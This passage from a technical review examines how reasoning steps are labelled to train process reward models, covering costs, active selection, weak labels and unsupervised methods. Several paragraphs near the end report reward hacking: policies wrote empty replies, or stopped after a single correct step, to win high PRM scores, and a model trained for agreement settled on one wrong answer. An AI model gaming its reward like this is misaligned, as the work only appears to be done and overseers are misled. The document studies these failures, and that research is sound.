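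A control experiment provides the best evidence that the selection itself helps. The team trained the same PRM further on 256,000 of the selected solutions and, separately, on 256,000 random ones from the whole million. The selected solutions gave consistently better results on ProcessBench. Their training loss was also about 0.05 higher, which suggests that they were harder. ActPRM would have selected about half of the random solutions anyway, so the difference between uncertain and confident solutions is probably larger than this comparison shows. No run used labels for all million solutions, so it is unclear whether the skipped half would have improved the results at that scale.

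Selecting whole solutions works less well when they are long. If 53% of solutions with about nine steps contain an uncertain step, and the steps are independent, each step has about an 8% chance of being uncertain. A correct trace of 30 steps would then go to the judge 92% of the time, and one of 154 steps, the average length in *Reasoning Jury*, would practically always go. To save anything on long traces, a project would have to send the judge individual passages with enough context to understand them.

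### Uncertainty in the model that wrote the solution

ActPRM uses the PRM's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) instead use the uncertainty of the model that wrote the solution, measured from the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens. Three models each wrote 32 solutions per problem for 3,500 problems. For each model and problem, the team kept the two most uncertain solutions with a right answer and the six most uncertain with a wrong one. About 40,000 solutions remained after the team removed badly formatted ones.

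They then labelled these using a form of Monte Carlo estimation that takes less compute. In a solution with a wrong answer, they started at the step where uncertainty rose most and ran completions from there. If the completions did badly enough, they labelled that step and everything after it wrong, and everything before it correct. Otherwise they tried the step with the next largest rise. At best, this took one set of completions instead of one for every step.

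Solutions with a right answer are not checked, and every step in them counts as correct. This is risky on hard problems, where solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps, and choosing the most uncertain solutions may increase the risk.

The measure of uncertainty is also doubtful. As printed, the formula divides each token's probability by the sum of all the token probabilities and takes the entropy of the result. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each score 1.39, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 1.21, although the model has become less certain. The score also grows with the number of tokens. If the code follows the formula, the method mostly selects long solutions and long steps.

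### What projects have paid

The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one of the few itemised costs for labelling traces step by step. They collected 1,018 traces in which open models complied with harmful requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 give each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels, such as overriding a refusal or noting a risk. This cost $22.38, or about 2 cents per trace.

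The job was cheap because Claude wrote very little. It used 33.8 million input tokens but only 0.3 million output tokens, about five per sentence, which is enough for a label without an explanation. In the judging that Duan and colleagues costed, by contrast, the reply is three times as long as the solution. Classifying a sentence by type may not need much reasoning, but checking a calculation often does, so a model judging correctness would probably be less accurate if it had to answer in five tokens.

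The quality of the labels is less clear than their price. People labelled 691 sentences with good agreement, but the team checked Claude mainly by comparing the distribution of its labels with that of the human labels. The distributions were similar, but that can't show whether individual labels are right.

*STOP* (2026), which shortens long traces, reports a similar price, less than $20 for 1,000 traces, for a more elaborate task. Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted the parts of each trace into types, arranged them in a tree and judged whether conclusions were correct.

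Records of several AI agents working together are more expensive to label. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of earlier benchmarks of these records, valuing people's time at $20 an hour.

| What is labelled | Who or what labels it | Cost per trace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of each sentence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.02 | Kakkar and colleagues |
| Structure and conclusions of a trace | Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.02 | *STOP* |
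| Type of failure in an agent trace | OpenAI's o1 | $1.80 | Ma and colleagues |
| Agent and step responsible for a failure | Three experts | $9.20 | Ma and colleagues |
| Errors in an agent trace | Five people in turn | $38 | Ma and colleagues |

Ma and colleagues pay nothing for their own labels. They build each task from small parts with known answers, so a program can check every action. This gives exact step labels for any number of new traces, but only for tasks that a program can generate.

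Figures from earlier studies allow similar conversions for mathematics. Pandit and colleagues spent 500 hours on 1,860 steps, which comes to $5.40 a step at $20 an hour, and mathematicians usually charge more. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) gives a price of $32.77 an hour for a cloud machine with eight A100 chips. At that rate, the Monte Carlo labels in *Beyond the First Error* cost about $94,000, or 9 cents a step.

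The choice of model can affect the cost far more than the number of judges. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts a self-hosted open model at $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. The same job of about 10,000 tokens would cost 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro and at most a quarter of a cent with the open model, a factor of about 140. Adding a second or third judge at the same price as the first only doubles or triples the bill.

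When labels are this cheap, selecting what to label may not be worth the effort. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech, GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28. Labelling only 530 selected comments cost $0.57, plus $6.14 for a one-off filtering of the comments with a Llama model. Selection therefore saved about $21, which an extra hour of an engineer's time would cancel out. Human labels in the same study cost 8.3 cents each, about 80 times as much, and at that price selection saves hundreds of dollars.

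### When a trained labeller pays for itself

A project that needs many labels can train a PRM on some of the judge's labels and use the PRM to label the remaining traces. Whether this saves money depends on how many traces need labels.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) gives a general formula for the cost of labelling with several models and several prompts. Per trace, it is

*c* = *ρ* × Σ (*T*ᵢₙ × *p*ᵢₙ + *T*ₒᵤₜ × *p*ₒᵤₜ)

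where the sum runs over every combination of judge and prompt, *T* is the number of tokens read or written, *p* is the price per token, and *ρ* allows for retries. If one reply in twenty is unusable and the judge has to answer again, *ρ* is about 1.05.

Now suppose that the project has judges label *n* traces for training, spends a fixed amount *K* on training and checking the PRM, and then pays *s* for each trace that the PRM scores. Labelling *N* traces costs *Nc* with the judges and *nc* + *K* + *Ns* with the PRM. The two are equal at

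*N* = (*nc* + *K*) / (*c* − *s*)

Suppose *n* = 50,000, the number of labels with which ActPRM reached an F1 of 67.3. At the cloud price above and the speed that Ding and colleagues measured, scoring a solution with a PRM costs about $0.0001. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per solution as scoring, so one training pass over the data costs $15, and ten trial runs cost $150. Having people check 300 steps, at sixteen minutes a step and $20 an hour, adds $1,600, so *K* = $1,750.

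If the judge receives 1,200 tokens of input and replies with 1,920 tokens, it costs about $0.35 with GPT-5.2 Pro and $0.0008 with a self-hosted model at the upper price. The middle row uses the $0.02 per trace from *STOP*.

| Judge | Cost per solution | Cost of 50,000 training labels | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.35 | $17,500 | 55,000 solutions |
| Small commercial model | $0.02 | $1,000 | 138,000 solutions |
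| Self-hosted open model | $0.0008 | $40 | 2.6 million solutions |

With an expensive judge, the break-even point is only slightly above the number of training labels. Training on 624,000 labels, as in the full version of ActPRM, would put it at about 634,000 solutions, so choosing the training data well matters a great deal. With a cheap judge, the labels cost almost nothing, and the break-even point depends mainly on the fixed costs. At the lower self-hosted price, it rises to tens of millions of solutions because the judge then costs little more than the PRM. The cloud price for the PRM dates from 2024, and a cheaper machine would lower the break-even point.

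How much ActPRM's selection saves depends on the same prices. In the large run, it left the judge with 498,733 fewer solutions to label. That would save about $175,000 with GPT-5.2 Pro but only $400 with the self-hosted model, and scoring the million solutions with the PRM would cost about $110 in either case.

One round of BCPG-NSA needed labels for only 14,896 wrong solutions, well below every break-even point in the table. The dedicated labeller that Yang and colleagues propose would therefore save money only if they used it for many rounds or could train it with far fewer than 50,000 labels, though it might still save time.

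The formula also assumes that the PRM's labels are as good as the judge's, and they usually aren't. ActPRM's final model scores 6.6 points below QwQ-32B on ProcessBench. A project can close part of that gap by scoring every solution with the PRM and sending only the uncertain ones to the judge, much as a cascade calls another judge only when the first two disagree. If a share *f* of the solutions goes to the judge, each solution costs *s* + *fc* on average. With ActPRM's share of 53% and a judge that costs $0.02 per solution, the average is $0.011. At all three judge prices in the table, this method costs less than judging every solution.

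## Learning from cheap and noisy step labels

Qwen's consensus filter needs a judge that is usually right, and it discards most of the data a team pays to label. A team may lack such a judge, especially outside mathematics, or the money to run one. It can still train a PRM on weak labels, which are cheap but often wrong, or without step labels.

### Sorting weak labels by reliability

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM for questions about gene activity, such as whether suppressing one gene in a type of cell changes the activity of another. Laboratory experiments supply the true answers, but nobody has labelled the steps. Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 solutions with 4.2 million steps, and each step got six weak labels. Three came from an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, given different background information in each prompt. The other three came from Monte Carlo estimation,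 each using a different small Qwen3 model as the completer. A majority vote set the final label.

The team then estimated how far to trust each label, using two signals. *Self-consensus* measures how well the six labels agree. If a share *p* of them accept the step, it is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)

which is 1 for a unanimous step, 0.86 for a split of five to one, and 0.75 for an even split. *Neighbourhood consensus* is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in the data. To find these, an embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar wording lie close together. A stricter version also requires the neighbours to concern similar genes.

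Neighbourhood consensus does not compare a step's labels with those of its neighbours. If a step's six labels are all positive and the six labels on each of its 20 neighbours are all negative, the step still gets the top score on both signals, although that contrast should raise suspicion.

A threshold on each signal sorts the steps into four groups. The last two columns give F1 for the final answers on a cell line left out of training, when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

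| Group | Labels agree on the step | Labels agree on similar steps | F1, trained on this group alone | F1, trained on this group and P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | 63.4 | – |
| P2 | Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| P3 | No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| P4 | No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

Training uses the groups in two ways. Masking leaves chosen groups out of the loss, so the PRM receives those steps as context but does not learn from their labels. Balanced sampling selects whole solutions by repeatedly finding the group whose share of the selected steps is furthest below a quarter and adding the solution richest in that group. Unlike Qwen's filter, it aims for as many doubtful steps as reliable ones. Chan and colleagues reason that steps with full agreement are mostly easy, so a PRM trained mainly on them would learn little.

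On the left-out cell line, training on 100,000 selected solutions gave an F1 of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000 unfiltered solutions. Like Qwen's filter, this selection reduces the amount of training but not the amount of labelling.

The PRMs trained on expert labels from PRM800K, which cover mathematics, scored about 57.5, seven points lower. PRMs trained on the unfiltered weak labels also outscored them, by 6.5 points, which suggests that the subject of the training data made most of the difference. There were no expert biology labels for comparison.

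Results on other tests are mixed. When a different model wrote the solutions, the full set averaged 73.7, against 72.3 and 72.4 for two versions of the selection. On questions that link genetic variants to disease, the selected sets led by 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points in accuracy, or three and two questions if the test had 290, as the percentages suggest. In one version of that test, training on P4 alone, supposedly the worst labels, gave 85.2%, while training on P1 alone, supposedly the best, gave 79.0%. In the other version, P1 led by two points.

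The labellers also had the true final answers, and the PRM may have learned mostly from those. Replacing Qwen3-32B with the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge barely changed the average F1 over four cell lines, from 68.5 to 68.6. When Qwen3-32B chose among the solutions itself, it scored 50.7, less than the 55.1 from taking a single solution with no selection. Chan and colleagues present this as weak-to-strong generalisation, an idea from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) in which a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. But the judge had the true answer when it labelled the solutions and presumably not when it chose among them. Comparison with a PRM trained only on whether each final answer was right would show how much the step labels add.

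### One pass with a reference solution

In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) give the judge a complete reference solution instead of just the final answer. The judge, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, labels all the steps in one reply. For each step, it lists the matching reference steps, explains the comparison, names the type of any error and gives a label.

The steps in a solution often don't match the reference steps one to one. Suppose Jake has 10 sweets, gives away 4 and buys 6. The reference may calculate 10 − 4 = 6 and then 6 + 6 = 12, while the solution writes 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 in one step. The judge has to compare that step with both reference steps. About 20% of the steps the team labelled by hand needed this kind of match.

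Labelling a solution to a competition problem took 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds on average, compared with 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds for a method that follows Math-Shepherd. Rizvi and colleagues call that method tree search, although it doesn't search a tree. It used 2.3 times as many tokens, whereas Duan and colleagues' estimates imply an 11.5-fold gap between Monte Carlo estimation and one judge's reply. The gap is probably smaller here because the 4,591 tokens include a long prompt with five worked examples.

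On 56 hand-labelled solutions to competition problems, SPARE got 76.2% of labels right and Monte Carlo estimation got 76.4%. SPARE accepted most of the correct steps but also too many wrong ones, while Monte Carlo estimation caught most of the wrong steps but rejected too many correct ones. The team suggests combining the two methods, and a consensus filter would remove many errors of both kinds.

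SPARE's leniency seems to carry over to the PRMs. On the part of ProcessBench drawn from MATH, the better of two PRMs passed 89.2% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 16.0% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 27.1. The other passed 91.6% of the sound solutions and located the error in 6.1% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 11.4. Rizvi and colleagues emphasise the high accuracy on sound solutions and the small training set of 40,500 examples, but a PRM that misses five errors out of six is of little use for labelling steps, however many sound solutions it passes.

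All of this work used clean references from existing datasets. Rizvi and colleagues expect a mistake in a reference to affect only the steps matched to it, but they have not tested this. Even if they are right, the mistake would affect the matching step in all 20 solutions the model writes for each problem.

A correct reference can also cause errors if the solution uses a different method. The prompt tells the judge to reject steps that don't match the reference or contradict it, though the judge may fall back on the question itself. If the reference for the multiples-of-7 problem uses the formula, a solution that adds the 14 terms one at a time has many correct subtotals that don't appear in the reference. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the reference. One problem asks for the 100th decimal digit of 6/7 = 0.857142…, which is the fourth digit of the repeating block,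 1. The judge accepted a step that used the sixth digit instead and gave it as 0, although it is 2.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that a judge given the correct final answer tended to accept flawed steps when a solution ended correctly and to reject sound ones when it didn't. Giving the judge the answer still raised the F1 of the resulting PRM on ProcessBench from 63.9 to 66.4, but labelling each solution 16 times without the answer and taking a majority vote on each step raised it to 67.5.

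### Scoring error positions without labels or answers

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use only a set of solutions and a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They place a marker after each step, "+" for correct or "−" for incorrect, and read the model's probability for each marker without having it write an explanation.

Let *p*ₜ be the probability of "+" after step *t* when all earlier steps have a "+". The score for a first error at step *j* is

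*S*(*j*) = log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − *p*ⱼ)

and the score for a solution with no error is the sum of all the log *p*ₜ. Suppose a solution has three steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Candidate | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | log 0.1 | −2.30 |
| First error at step 2 | log 0.9 + log 0.7 | −0.46 |
| First error at step 3 | log 0.9 + log 0.3 + log 0.4 | −2.23 |
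| No error | log 0.9 + log 0.3 + log 0.6 | −1.82 |

The second candidate has the highest score, so the first error is most likely at step 2.

The method works like an ordinary LLM judge that answers with probabilities, except that it scores about 13 solutions together. It puts them one after another in a single input, each with markers for a candidate error position, and averages their scores. The earlier solutions and their markers act as worked examples for the later ones. If the first solution has a "−" after a sign error, the model will probably give "−" a higher probability after a similar error in the fifth. The best set of positions is the one with the highest average score.

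However, a plausible set of labels can be useless. If every solution so far has only "+" markers, another "+" becomes likely whatever the step contains. The team found that the score could favour labels that put every error at the first step or mark no errors at all. They therefore subtract a penalty from the score when more than about 75% of the batch, weighted by solution length, falls into these two categories. The penalty would also apply to a batch of easy problems in which most solutions are sound, so the method works best on a mixed batch.

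The team trains the PRM with reinforcement learning. The PRM proposes an error position for each solution, and training makes positions with a high joint score more likely. An extra term keeps the PRM from settling on positions too early. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data. Once trained, the PRM scores each solution separately, like any other PRM.

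The table compares its ProcessBench F1 with the better SPARE model and with Qwen's PRM trained on human labels.

| Judge | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARE, 3B | 27.1 | 19.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scoring each solution alone | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM, 14B | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| PRM trained on human labels, 7B | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The unsupervised PRM clearly improves on the model it started from. It averages 48.4 when the grade-school problems are included, eight points below the human-labelled PRM. Both learned from PRM800K solutions, but the human-labelled PRM also used the dataset's labels and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Qwen's released 7B PRM scores another 17 points higher.

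When the PRM picks one of eight solutions, the gap almost disappears. The unsupervised PRM averages 60.1% over three benchmarks, and the supervised ones average between 60.0% and 60.8%. Gadetsky and colleagues argue that picking solutions matters more than locating errors. But the test barely separates good PRMs from bad ones, as Zhang and colleagues found. The released Math-Shepherd PRM scores 60.4% on it, although it is poor at finding errors.

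In reinforcement learning with a supervised PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B soon learned to write empty or nearly empty replies, which the PRM scored highly. With the unsupervised PRM, training ran to the end without this collapse. Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited the unsupervised PRM by writing one correct step and stopping. Asked to solve |2*n* − 7| = 3, it stated the two cases but solved neither, and scored 0.99. The team then trained an ordinary PRM on the unsupervised PRM's labels, and the empty replies did not return. The difference therefore seems to come from the labels, even though the unsupervised PRM's labels are less accurate than human ones.

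The same base model can produce much better labels if it writes out its checks. When Rahman and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, also without labels or true answers, the resulting PRM scored 61.8 on ProcessBench with one written check per solution and 65.1 with a vote among 16. They used different problems and solutions, so the comparison with 48.4 is rough. Still, a project that can run one written check per solution should probably try that before joint scoring.

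### Random and systematic errors

Each method depends on something different:

| Method | What it needs | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Several weak labels per step, and true answers | The labellers make the same mistake on many similar steps |
| Rizvi and colleagues | A correct reference solution for each problem | The judge accepts wrong steps, or rejects valid steps that take another route |
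| Gadetsky and colleagues | Solutions and a capable base model | The base model's misconceptions score well because they are consistent |

Agreement removes random errors and can expose a systematic error that only some of the labellers make, but it can't remove an error that they all make. Rahman and colleagues provide a rough measure of the random errors. They labelled 788 steps themselves, without looking at the automatic labels. A single check by the judge matched their labels on 76% of steps and a vote among 16 checks matched on 89%, so voting removed a little over half of the mismatches. The mismatches on the remaining 11% of steps must be mostly errors that the judge makes consistently, plus any mistakes in the team's own labels.

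Combining different labelling methods can work better than repeating one, since an LLM judge and a completer tend to make different errors. But the six labellers in the biology project are less independent than they look, because all of them are Qwen3 models with access to the true answer. Suppose the true answer is that a gene has no effect, and a solution reaches it through an invented pathway. A completer that usually answers "no effect" will reach the true answer from almost any step, and a judge that has the true answer may accept the pathway because it leads there. All six labels can then be wrong. Similar steps in other solutions will probably get the same wrong labels, which puts the whole cluster in P1, the most trusted group. Neighbourhood consensus is therefore poorly suited to detecting systematic errors.

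Chan and colleagues also prove that a PRM can be more accurate than its training labels. Their proof covers scattered mistakes but not clusters of identical ones, because it assumes that the reliability score equals the true probability that a label is right, that neighbouring steps have the same true label, and that wrong labels lie close to right ones. Joint scoring has a similar weakness, since a base model that accepts a false rule in one solution can raise the score by accepting it in the next.

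Correcting a systematic error in labels requires some knowledge of its direction. Monte Carlo labels often place a reasoning error later than it occurs, so Ding and colleagues soften the labels on the steps just before the labelled error. They also adjust the scores for how often the completer solves the problem. Both corrections use information that vote counts don't contain.

Training directly for agreement can create systematic errors. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the most common of its 16 answers to a problem. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. After 150 training steps, performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.
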